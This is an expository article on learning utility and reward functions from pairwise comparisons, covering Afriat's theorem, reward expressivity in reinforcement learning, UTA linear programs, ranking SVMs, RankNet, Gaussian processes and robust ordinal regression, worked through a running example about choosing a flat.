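This result is a version of Farkas' lemma. *Revealed Preference and Systems of Polynomial Inequalities* (2016), a textbook chapter, gives a form in which the zᵢ are whole numbers, if the features are whole numbers or fractions. The second statement then describes a list of comparisons, possibly with repeats, in which the preferred alternatives have the same total of every feature as the rejected ones. For the person who likes balance, the preferred flats are E and E, with totals of 10 and 10, and the rejected flats are A and F, with the same totals. Such a list proves that no weights fit, and anyone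 can check it by addition.

A cycle is a certificate whatever the features, because each alternative in it appears once as preferred and once as rejected. Osborne and Rubinstein's exercise about rooms and floors has a certificate without a cycle. The three preferred options have 5, 4 and 2 rooms and are on floors 12, 5 and 20. The three rejected options have the same numbers of rooms and are on the same floors, but in different combinations. Any function that adds a number for the rooms to a number for the floor gives both groups the same total, so it can't give the preferred option the higher value in every comparison.

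If the weights must also be positive, a certificate is easier to find, because the preferred alternatives' totals only need to be no higher than those of the rejected ones. For example, a preference for D (4, 6) over B (5, 6) fits a linear function with a negative weight on space, but none with positive weights. In either case, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can efficiently determine whether suitable weights exist.

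### Purchases at given prices

A single purchase can imply infinitely many comparisons. A shopper who spends €6 on a basket of food has turned down every other basket she could have bought for €6 or less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which a utility function can explain a finite list of purchases.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem as follows. The data are the prices pₜ and the basket xₜ for each purchase t, and pₜ · x is the cost of basket x at those prices. A utility function explains the data if each chosen basket has at least as much utility as everything the shopper could have afforded at the time. A function that gives every basket the same number would explain any data, so the function must also increase when a basket contains more. Two kinds of comparison follow:

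- If xₛ cost no more than xₜ at purchase t, then xₜ is at least as good as xₛ.
- If xₛ cost strictly less, then xₜ is strictly better, because the shopper could have bought xₛ and had money left for a little more of everything.

Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), no cycle in these comparisons includes a strict preference. This is the same condition as the one for ties.

Suppose rice costs €1 a kilo and beans cost €2, and a shopper buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans for €5. She could have had 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans for €4, so she must strictly prefer what she bought. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans for €5, although her previous basket would cost only €4. She must therefore strictly prefer each basket to the other, which violates GARP.

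Afriat's theorem says that GARP is sufficient as well as necessary. The purchases satisfy it exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of basket t, and the multiplier λₜ is roughly what an extra euro was worth to the shopper at purchase t. The bracket is how much more basket s costs than basket t at the prices of purchase t. In the example with rice and beans, the bracket is −1 both times, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if both are positive.

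*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) gives an example that passes. The table shows three purchases of two goods, which we can again call rice and beans, and what each basket would have cost at each set of prices.

| Purchase | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
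| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

At purchase 1, the shopper could have afforded either of the other baskets. At purchase 2 she could have afforded basket 3 but not basket 1, and at purchase 3 she could have afforded neither of the others. The comparisons contain no cycle, and the utilities 3/4, 1/2 and 0 with multipliers 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 satisfy all the inequalities.

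The multipliers can't all be the same in this example. If they were all 1, the inequalities for purchases 2 and 3 would require u₃ ≤ u₂ − 2 and u₂ ≤ u₃ + 1, which contradict each other. With multipliers of 1/4 and 1/2, they become u₃ ≤ u₂ − 1/2 and u₂ ≤ u₃ + 1/2, and both can hold. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) interprets the theorem in terms of graphs, and this rescaling is central to that interpretation. If GARP holds, some choice of multipliers always removes such contradictions. The paper also notes that a computer can check GARP and find the utilities and multipliers in time that grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

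Passing the test may reveal very little about a shopper's preferences. Fostel and colleagues point out that if, on each trip, she could not have afforded any of the baskets she bought on other trips, the inequalities have solutions that rank the baskets in any order. Failing the test may not rule out a utility function either. Dziewulski and colleagues mention that a shopper who has one can still violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units, because she may be unable to spend her last euro.

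### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

Once the learner has the numbers uₜ and λₜ, it is easy to write down a utility function for every possible basket:

U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + λₜ (pₜ · x − pₜ · xₜ) over all purchases t

The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. For any basket x that the shopper could have afforded at purchase t, the bracket is zero or negative, so U(x) is at most uₜ, and the function explains her choice.

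This function is also concave, because the minimum of several linear functions always is. Concavity means that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the same mixture of their utilities. For example, a basket halfway between two others has at least their average utility. So if any increasing utility function explains a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too, and the list cannot be used to show that the shopper's utility function is not concave.

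This doesn't mean that people's utility functions are concave. Suppose someone dislikes mixtures and prefers both (8, 2) and (2, 8) to (5, 5), where the numbers are now kilos of rice and beans. Whatever the prices, (5, 5) costs the average of the other two, so whenever she can afford it, she can also afford at least one of the baskets she prefers. She will never buy (5, 5), so her purchases will never show how little she likes it. Polisson and Renou quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

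Direct questions can reveal non-concave preferences that purchases do not reveal. If she says she prefers both (8, 2) and (2, 8) to (5, 5), no concave utility function fits her answers, because it would have to give (5, 5) at least the average utility of the other two.

Polisson and Renou attribute the result to having finite data and being free to choose the utility numbers. Only the order of the utilities matters, so the learner can make each gap between them smaller than the one below it, as with the gaps of 1/2 and 1/4 in their example. Expected utility, however, fixes the relative sizes of the gaps, so choices between lotteries can refute concavity.

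### Tasks with many steps

The alternatives can also be whole courses of action. In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from the starting state, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers can always find a reward function that makes the policies' values match the order the developers want.

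Even when the comparisons contain no cycle, there may be no reward function that satisfies them all. Suppose a delivery robot goes down one corridor and then another, and can keep left or right in each. Staff want it to stay on the same side, so they prefer left–left and right–right to left–right and right–left. The two preferred policies together include each action in each corridor exactly once, and so do the two rejected policies. A reward function that adds up a value for each action in each corridor therefore gives both pairs the same total, so the preferred policies can't both be better than the rejected ones.

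This is the certificate for linear functions again. A policy's value is

value = Σ R(s, a) × ρ(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. The number ρ(s, a) is how often the agent can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The rewards are the weights and the frequencies are the features.

Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. In another example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. They prove that each of three kinds of task includes impossible cases: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

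Their linear program determines whether any reward function can express a given task in a given environment. It computes the frequencies ρ for the policies involved, then looks for rewards that put each preferred policy ahead of the other by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program returns those rewards; otherwise, no reward function satisfies all the comparisons.

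There can be far too many policies to compare them all. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 59,049. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, however, the program only needs to compare them with their neighbours, which are the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, a single acceptable policy has 20 neighbours. This works because an agent can get from any policy to the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. A path that starts outside the acceptable set has to pass through a neighbour to get in, so if the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours, they also beat everything further away.

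Requiring ties makes a task harder to express. Suppose every policy except right–right is acceptable to the robot's developers. A reward for keeping left in each corridor makes all three acceptable policies better than right–right. But if the three must also be equally good, no reward function works, because right–right would then have the same value as the others.

To test how common impossible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

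Developers can sometimes solve the problem by changing what counts as a state. If the robot's state in the second corridor includes the side it kept to in the first, they can reward it for staying on that side. This is like replacing the linear function for the flats with one that can favour balance. However, including history in the state can add many more states, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

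*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a later theorem by Bowling and colleagues about which preferences a reward function can represent when policies may depend on the agent's whole history. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further condition about time. Roughly, adding the same step before two possible futures must shrink the difference in their value by the discount factor, which determines how much less later rewards count. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. In some cases the agent then needs two reward numbers instead of one, with the second only breaking ties in the first, as closeness did for the person who always put space first.

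## How does a learner find a utility function that fits?

For the flats, the learner needs a weight w that satisfies both of the person's comparisons. B ≻ A requires

5w + 6(1 − w) > 8w + 2(1 − w)

which simplifies to w < 4/7, or about 0.571. A ≻ C requires

8w + 2(1 − w) > 2w + 7(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 5/11, or about 0.455. Every w between 5/11 and 4/7 fits, and no other w does.

The learner still has to pick one of these weights, and the choice affects whether flat D ranks above A. The utility of A is 2 + 6w and the utility of D is 6 − 2w, so A has the higher utility if w is above 0.5, and D does if w is below 0.5. All the methods below can find a function that fits, and they differ mainly in how they choose among the functions that do.

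### Cutting down the space of weights

With separate weights a and b for space and closeness, her comparisons require −3a + 4b > 0 and 6a − 5b > 0. If we plot each pair of weights as a point on a plane, each condition rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. The remaining points form a wedge in which b is between 0.75 and 1.2 times a.

With three features, each comparison divides the three-dimensional space of weights along a plane and rules out the weights on one side. The remaining side is called a half-space. The same applies with more features. The weights that fit every comparison lie in all the half-spaces.

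The learner can also use this picture to choose the next question. Asking about A and D would cut the interval for w at 0.5, close to its middle, so either answer would rule out a large part of it. Asking about B and D would not narrow the interval, because B is just as close to work and has more space. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, the modeler designs each question so that the two possible answers split the remaining set of functions.

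Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used this approach to find out what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared pairs of imaginary results for the whole system, each described by six numbers, such as the average years of life gained per heart and the distance hearts travel. The learner had to find six weights that add up to 1. For up to 30 questions, it aimed each cut at the analytic centre of the remaining weights, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. For the flats, that point is at w ≈ 0.513, which puts A slightly ahead of D.

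Cuts through the centre work well in practice, but nobody has proved a limit on how many questions they need to reach a given accuracy. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore switched to a slower algorithm with a proven limit if the remaining set was still too large. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. In simulations, 250 randomly chosen questions were not enough to reach the same accuracy.

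Those numbers depend on the utility function being linear. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that if utility can be any function that never falls when a feature improves, the information needed to find the best outcome for two people can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Linear programming

A weighted average assumes that every extra point of space adds the same amount of utility. Decision analysts often want something more flexible. Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos introduced a method called UTA (for *utilités additives*) in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982). It looks for a separate function for each feature and adds them up:

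U = u₁(space) + u₂(closeness)

Each of these functions consists of straight lines between breakpoints that the analyst chooses. Suppose both features run from 0 to 10, with a breakpoint at 5. The learner then needs only four numbers, which are the values s₅ and s₁₀ of having 5 or 10 for space, and the values c₅ and c₁₀ of having 5 or 10 for closeness. Everything else follows by interpolation. Flat A has 8 for space, which is 60% of the way from 5 to 10, and 2 for closeness, which is 40% of the way from 0 to 5. The utilities of the three flats she ranked are

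- U(A) = 0.4s₅ + 0.6s₁₀ + 0.4c₅
- U(B) = s₅ + 0.8c₅ + 0.2c₁₀
- U(C) = 0.4s₅ + 0.6c₅ + 0.4c₁₀

These are curved functions of the features but linear functions of the four unknowns, so a linear program can find them. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, set out the general program. For the flats, it is to minimize

F = σ⁺(A) + σ⁻(A) + σ⁺(B) + σ⁻(B) + σ⁺(C) + σ⁻(C)

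subject to

- U(B) + σ⁺(B) − σ⁻(B) ≥ U(A) + σ⁺(A) − σ⁻(A) + ε
- U(A) + σ⁺(A) − σ⁻(A) ≥ U(C) + σ⁺(C) − σ⁻(C) + ε
- s₁₀ ≥ s₅ ≥ 0 and c₁₀ ≥ c₅ ≥ 0
- s₁₀ + c₁₀ = 1
- σ⁺ ≥ 0 and σ⁻ ≥ 0 for every flat

The σ's are errors, the amounts by which a flat's utility is raised or lowered to get the order right, and F is the total adjustment. The small positive number ε turns "greater than" into a requirement that a linear program can handle. The third line is the monotonicity constraint, which ensures that more space or closeness never makes a flat worse. The fourth is the normalization, which fixes the scale by giving a flat with 10 for both features a utility of 1.

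If the smallest possible F is 0, the program needs no adjustments and has found a function that fits. If F is above 0, no function of this form puts the flats in her order with gaps of at least ε. Unless ε is tiny, a function with smaller gaps may still give the right order. For example, with no breakpoint at 5, the functions are straight lines and the only unknown is again the weight w. The gaps are then (4 − 7w)/10 and (11w − 5)/10. At ε = 0.05, only w = 0.5 works, and at ε = 0.06 no weight does, even though an interval of weights gives the right order.

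When the total error F is above 0, one remedy Greco and colleagues list is to add breakpoints. This works for the person who likes balance and prefers flat E (5, 5) to both flat A (8, 2) and flat F (2, 8). Straight lines cannot fit her comparisons. With a breakpoint at 5, the learner can set all four unknowns to 0.5, so that anything above 5 adds no utility. Flat E then has a utility of 1, and flats A and F each have 0.7.

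The 1982 version of the method had one error for each alternative. Siskos (2018), in *UTA Methods & Applications*, explains that this worked poorly for alternatives whose utility needed to come down, so he and Yannacopoulos introduced the pair of errors in 1985. He also gives a variant that attaches errors to comparisons instead of alternatives, for people who compare some pairs without ranking everything.

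The same kind of program can handle lotteries, because expected utility is linear in the utilities of the prizes. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), a person chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, and each answer becomes a linear constraint on the utility values at the breakpoints.

### Many solutions to the same program

A linear program with F = 0 usually has many solutions. Siskos illustrates this with someone who ranks five ways to make a journey: a fast suburban train first, two metro routes tied for second, then a bus, then a taxi. The features are price, travel time and the chance of getting a seat. The program finds a perfect fit. To see what else would fit, Siskos looks, for each feature, for a solution that gives it as much weight as possible.

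| Solution | Price | Time | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one found | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Most weight on price | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Most weight on time | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Most weight on comfort | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Average of the three extremes | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The weight of a feature here is the utility gained by going from its worst level to its best. Every row reproduces the traveller's ranking exactly, yet price could be almost all that matters to her or barely matter. Siskos uses the average, which also fits because averaging solutions to linear constraints gives another solution. The average is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the traveller's ranking supports it over the others. Greco and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and prefer to work with all the functions that fit.

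The flats have the same problem. With s₅ = s₁₀ = 0.5, c₅ = 0.25 and c₁₀ = 0.5, the utilities are 0.8 for B, 0.7 for D, 0.6 for A and 0.55 for C. With s₅ = 0.275, s₁₀ = 0.55, c₅ = 0.225 and c₁₀ = 0.45, they are 0.545 for B, 0.53 for A, 0.49 for D and 0.425 for C. Both solutions have F = 0 if ε is 0.01, but they rank A and D in opposite orders.

### The largest margin

The large-margin algorithm that Herbrich and colleagues developed finds the smallest weights that give every comparison a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the amount by which the preferred alternative's utility exceeds the other's. It minimizes the weights because the learner could otherwise make every margin larger just by doubling them. This is equivalent to fixing the length of the weight vector and making the smallest margin as large as possible.

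For the flats, the learner minimizes a² + b² subject to

−3a + 4b ≥ 1 and 6a − 5b ≥ 1

If we multiply the first inequality by 11/9 and the second by 7/9, then add them, we get a + b ≥ 2. For any two numbers, a² + b² is at least (a + b)²/2, so here it is at least 2. It equals 2 only if a = b = 1, and these weights satisfy both inequalities with margins of exactly 1.

The utilities are therefore 10 for A, 11 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. A and D tie.

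These weights are the same as those from the regression on the invented scores 3, 2 and 1, because both margins happen to equal 1. But the algorithm only requires each margin to be at least 1, so if the person added that she prefers B to C, the weights would stay the same, because B is already 2 ahead of C.

Herbrich and colleagues justify preferring a wide margin with a bound on how often a function that fits the training pairs will misorder new pairs. The bound falls as the margin grows, because functions that must leave wide gaps can produce fewer orders and so are less likely to fit by luck. It assumes that the new objects come from the same source as the old ones. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, offer another justification. If the learner believes beforehand that each weight follows a normal distribution around 0, the smallest weights that satisfy the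 constraints are also the most probable.

That assumption can lead to odd results when there is little data. Suppose the learner has only one comparison, in which she prefers B to A. The smallest weights with a margin of 1 are −0.12 for space and 0.16 for closeness, because B has less space and is closer to work, and the algorithm attributes her preference to both differences. It would predict that C, the smallest flat, is her favourite. Her second comparison, A ≻ C, corrects this. The UTA program's monotonicity constraint rules out negative weights, so it would not have made this mistake.

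The result can also depend on the units. If the learner had recorded space on a scale of 0 to 20, the same single comparison would have made her apparent dislike of space four times as strong relative to closeness. With both of her comparisons, the units make no difference, but with more features they often do.

### Ranking search results

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims applied the large-margin method to web searches and called it the ranking SVM, after the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. In one of his examples, a user clicks the first, third and seventh links in a list of results. If she read from the top, she passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, and links 2, 4, 5 and 6 before choosing link 7, which gives the learner five comparisons. The click on link 1 gives none because she had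 not passed over anything.

The features describe how well a page matches a query, for example how many words they share. Once the learner has the weights, it calculates each page's utility and sorts the pages by it. Joachims reports that after a couple of hundred training examples, the method ranked results better than Google for the group of users it had learned from. Clicks are unreliable evidence, so his version also allows violations of the constraints but penalizes them.

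### Kernels

The large-margin weights are always a sum of the difference vectors, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. For the flats, the multipliers are the 11/9 and 7/9 from the proof:

(1, 1) = 11/9 × (−3, 4) + 7/9 × (6, −5)

To find the multipliers and then the utility of a new flat, the learner only needs products of the form x · y, where x and y are the features of two flats. It can therefore replace x · y with another function K(x, y), called a kernel, that equals the same kind of product for a longer list of features. For example, the kernel

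K(x, y) = (x · y)²

is what we would get by replacing the features x₁ and x₂ with x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂². The learner can thus fit a curved function without ever calculating the longer list.

We can try this kernel on the person who prefers E to A and F. By symmetry, both of her comparisons have the same multiplier, which turns out to be 1/648. The resulting utility function is

u = −(space − closeness)²/36

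It gives E a utility of 0 and the other two flats −1, so it fits both comparisons with margins of exactly 1. But it rates a flat with 1 for space and 1 for closeness as highly as E. Her answers don't rule this out, since the three flats she compared all have a total of 10, but few people would rank flats that way. A more flexible function makes a fit easier to find, but it also makes the result depend more on the learner's assumptions.

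Domshlak and Joachims use a form of utility function that can represent any preference order. They describe each alternative by yes-or-no attributes and give a separate weight to every combination of attribute values. With 20 attributes, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, but a kernel makes the calculation feasible. The method also accepts general statements, such as a preference for automatic transmission in minivans, by turning them into constraints on the weights.

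They tested it on film ratings from 45 users. The users had given only ratings, so the researchers used another program to derive general statements from those ratings, such as that a user preferred 1980s thrillers to certain horror films. The utility functions put about 27% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. The statements were wrong for 24% of pairs, so turning them into a single consistent order lost little accuracy. Kernels that allowed larger combinations of attributes did better once there were many statements, which suggests that simple sums of attributes didn't fully describe these users' preferences.

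### When there are too many pairs

When a person compares flats, each answer gives the learner one constraint. If she sorts objects into ranks instead, the number of constraints can grow with the square of the number of objects. For example, a user who has rated 300 films can supply up to 44,850 pairs, and the table of products between those pairs would have about 2 billion entries.

In *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, Shashua and Levin tried to run the method of Herbrich and colleagues on a large set of film ratings and found that it took too much computation. They proposed comparing each film with thresholds between the ranks instead of with other films, which limits the problem's size to at most twice the number of films. This helps only if the data come with ranks, but there is usually less need for it otherwise, because data collected as separate comparisons usually contain far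 fewer pairs.

### Training a neural network

A neural network computes its output from the features in several layers, with a large number of adjustable parameters. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained such networks on pairs of search results and called the method RankNet. Their network takes one result at a time and gives it a number. If x should rank above y, the cost for that pair is

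cost = ln(1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

The loss is 0.05 when u(x) is 3 points above u(y), 0.69 when they are equal, and 3.05 when u(x) is 3 points below. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. For each pair, the program calculates how each parameter affects u(x) and u(y), and uses the difference between the two effects.

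We can illustrate the procedure with the linear function for the flats, which is the simplest possible network. Each comparison moves the weights in the direction of its difference vector, (−3, 4) or (6, −5), and moves them further when the current function does worse on that comparison. In the table, both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

| Steps taken | a | b | u(B) − u(A) | u(A) − u(C) |
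|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.050 | −0.65 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

After one step, B and A are in the wrong order, so that comparison has a larger effect on the next step. After two steps, the utilities agree with both comparisons. A then has a utility of 0.963, slightly above D's 0.944.

Training could continue forever, because scaling up weights that fit the comparisons always lowers the loss. In the long run, nearly all of the change in the weights comes from the comparisons with the smallest margins. This slowly turns the weights of a linear function towards the large-margin direction, where A and D tie. In a network with many layers, the function that training reaches also depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and when the developer stops training.

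Extra flexibility helps only with enough data. Burges and colleagues created two artificial ranking tasks with 50 features and compared a linear function with a small two-layer network. A separate random network determined the correct order in one task, and a random polynomial was part of the rule in the other.

| Training examples | Network task, linear | Network task, two layers | Polynomial task, linear | Polynomial task, two layers |
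|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.4% | 82.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| 500 | 88.9% | 88.8% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 2,500 | 89.9% | 96.9% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| 12,500 | 90.1% | 97.7% | 69.0% | 69.3% |

The figures are the percentages of new pairs that each model put in the right order. The two-layer network did much better than a linear function from 2,500 examples onwards when the true rule resembled the network's design. On the polynomial task, it did hardly better than the linear function even with 12,500 examples.

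RankNet gives each search result its own number. A network that instead compared two results at a time would have to examine 499,500 pairs to rank 1,000 results, which is too slow for a search engine. It could also predict cycles, like the pair classifiers that Herbrich and colleagues discuss. Ceberio and Kreinovich, in *A Modification of Backpropagation Enables Neural Networks to Learn Preferences*, point out that a network that gives each alternative its own number makes transitive predictions throughout training, even when they are wrong. Reward models for language models also give each answer a number, but use a much larger network.

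### Keeping a distribution over functions

A learner can keep a probability distribution over utility functions instead of choosing one. A Bayesian learner starts with a distribution called the prior and updates it with each comparison. If the answers contain no errors, each update removes the functions that don't fit the answer and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

If utility is a linear function of space and closeness, the person's two comparisons leave a wedge of possible directions for the weights (a, b), about 13.3 degrees wide. A is better than D in 8.1 of those degrees, so a learner that starts with every direction equally likely gives a 61% chance that she prefers A to D. The large-margin method reported a tie because it used only a single point in the wedge.

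Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior that does not assume any particular formula. In a Gaussian process, the utilities of any set of alternatives follow a joint normal distribution, and a kernel determines how strongly they are correlated. A common choice is

K(x, y) = exp(−κ/2 × squared distance between x and y)

With this kernel, alternatives with similar features probably have similar utilities, and κ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

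This prior reverses the prediction about the flats. D is as close as B and has only one point less space, so its utility is probably near B's, and she likes B better than A. With κ = 0.5, the starting value that Chu and Ghahramani suggest for two features, the learner gives D about a 70% chance of beating A. It gives B only a 73% chance of beating D, even though B is just as close and has more space, because the prior doesn't assume that more space is better.

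Chu and Ghahramani allow for errors by adding random noise to the utilities, and then approximate the updated distribution with a normal one. Their program first finds the most probable utilities by minimizing the sum of two penalties. One is for comparisons in the wrong order, much as in RankNet. The other is for utilities that the prior makes unlikely, and it plays the same role as the length of the weights in the large-margin method. The learner can also choose the value of κ that makes the person's answers in the training data most probable.

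The Gaussian process's calculation time grows with the cube of the number of alternatives but hardly depends on the number of comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani compared it with a support vector machine, whose calculation time grew roughly with the number of comparisons to the power of 2.2, so ten times as many comparisons took about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process also had a lower average error on all five of their datasets of numerical features, for example 12.1% against 15.3% on one about computer hardware, and the difference was statistically significant on three. The two methods did about equally well on a set of medical documents.

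Later researchers have extended both kinds of Bayesian learner. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers people who cannot distinguish between similar alternatives and people with several conflicting utilities. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* describes Sauré and Vielma's method for linear functions, which keeps an approximately normal distribution over the weights and uses it to choose the next question.

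### Which assumption to choose

All the methods fit everything the person said about the flats. The result for A and D depends on what else the learner assumes.

| Method | What decides among the functions that fit | A or D? |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | The middle of the remaining weights | A, slightly |
| UTA | The solution the program happens to find, or an average | Either |
| Large margin, linear | The smallest weights | Tie |
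| Gradient descent, linear, two steps | The starting point, step size and stopping time | A, slightly |
| Bayesian, linear | Every direction equally likely beforehand | A, 61% |
| Gaussian process | Similar flats have similar utilities | D, 70% |

More comparisons can show whether an assumption suits a particular person. After their learner had finished, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten more random questions and checked the answers against that person's linear utility function. The functions predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when questions that participants called too close to decide were excluded. Many of the remaining errors were small. Counting a prediction as correct if the function rated the rejected option at most 0.1 higher than the chosen one raises the figure to 93.6%.

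They also gave language models 13 participants' answers and written explanations, and asked the models to predict the same ten choices. The models could use nonlinear patterns as well as linear ones. Their best result was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the linear functions. This suggests that assuming linearity reduced accuracy little for these people and these six features. The test doesn't show that linear functions are better, because the difference is only four answers out of 130.

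## How much do comparisons determine?

The person looking for a flat has not said whether she prefers A to D, but the learner could find out by asking her. Other questions would remain even if she ranked all the flats. For example, the ranking would not show whether she would give up A for an even chance of B or C.

### Necessary and possible preferences

A learner who does not want to pick one of the functions that fit can look for conclusions that hold for all of them. Greco and colleagues use two definitions:

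- x is necessarily at least as good as y if U(x) ≥ U(y) for every utility function that fits the comparisons.
- x is possibly at least as good as y if U(x) ≥ U(y) for at least one of them.

Decision analysts call this approach robust ordinal regression. It keeps the constraints of the UTA linear program, drops the error terms and changes the objective. The program first minimizes U(x) − U(y). If the minimum is zero or more, x is necessarily at least as good as y. The program then maximizes the same difference, and if the maximum is zero or more, x is possibly at least as good as y.

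If utility is a weighted average of space and closeness, the person's two comparisons put the weight w between 5/11 and 4/7. The table shows how much the differences can change as w varies over that range.

| Difference | Formula | Smallest | Largest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(B) − U(D) | w | 0.45 | 0.57 | B is necessarily better |
| U(D) − U(C) | 3w − 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 | D is necessarily better |
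| U(A) − U(D) | 8w − 4 | −0.36 | 0.57 | Open: A is better if w > 1/2, D if w < 1/2 |

The learner could rank B above D without her answers, since B has more space and is just as close to work. It inferred D ≻ C from her preference for A over C, which showed that space matters enough to her to make D better than C as well.

Necessary preferences are transitive but usually leave some pairs undecided. Every pair has a possible preference in at least one direction, but possible preferences need not be transitive. For example, suppose a fifth flat, G, scores 4.2 for space and 6 for closeness, which makes it slightly larger than D. D may be better than A, and A may be better than G, but D cannot be better than G.

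Which preferences are necessary also depends on the functions the learner allows. Greco and colleagues allow any sum of functions of the features, as long as more of a feature never lowers utility. They don't need to choose breakpoints, because the program only uses each function's values at the alternatives' features. With these functions, D ≻ C is no longer necessary. She might find a flat with less than 5 for space too small, and not care about space beyond that. If having at least 5 adds 0.5, and closeness adds 0 at 2, 0.2 at 6 and 0.3 at 7, the utilities are 0.7 for B, 0.5 for A, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D. This fits both of her comparisons and puts C above D.

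The wider set of functions can still support useful conclusions. Greco and colleagues give an invented example of the head of a farm-tool company who needs to hire a sales manager. Each candidate has scores for sales experience, international experience and human qualities. He has attended only four of the interviews, and prefers Fourny to Fleichman. Calvet, whom he has not met, scores higher than Fourny on all three criteria, so every function that fits must rank Calvet above Fleichman, even though Fleichman has more international experience (55 against 40).

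If the learner allowed functions that can represent any order, the only necessary preferences would be those that follow by transitivity. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, address this problem for sets of things, such as combinations of frozen yogurt flavours. Flavours may go well together or clash, so a fully general function needs a separate number for every combination. Gilbert and colleagues consider only the simplest functions that fit the data. Their program predicts a preference if all of these functions agree on it, and otherwise makes no prediction.

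### What the order leaves open

Suppose the person ranks every flat in the city and never makes a mistake. Any change to the utilities that keeps their order will still fit her ranking. This doesn't matter if she only wants the best flat on a list, but it does if she has to take a risk.

For example, she might have to choose between signing for A today and applying for B, where she has an even chance of being accepted. If she is turned down, A will be gone and she will have to take C.

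Utilities of 10, 9 and 1 for B, A and C fit her comparisons. The application then has an expected utility of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, which is less than A's 9, so she should sign for A. Utilities of 10, 2 and 1 also fit, but the application's 5.5 is now more than A's 2, so she should apply for B. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 8/9 with the first set of utilities, or above 1/9 with the second.

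Even if she compared a thousand more flats, it wouldn't help the learner choose between these two sets of numbers. More data of the same kind can also fail to help when people don't pay full attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who choose partly by default. If the learner knows neither how closely they paid attention nor what their defaults are, any reward function can explain how often they chose each answer.

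### What a restricted form adds

The learner can close part of this gap by assuming that utility has a particular form. If it is a weighted average of space and closeness, A is better than the average of B and C exactly when w is above 1/2. Her two comparisons don't determine whether it is, but comparisons between more flats would narrow down w. If w turned out to be 0.55, the utilities would be 5.45 for B, 5.3 for A and 4.25 for C. The application would have an expected utility of 4.85, so she should sign for A.

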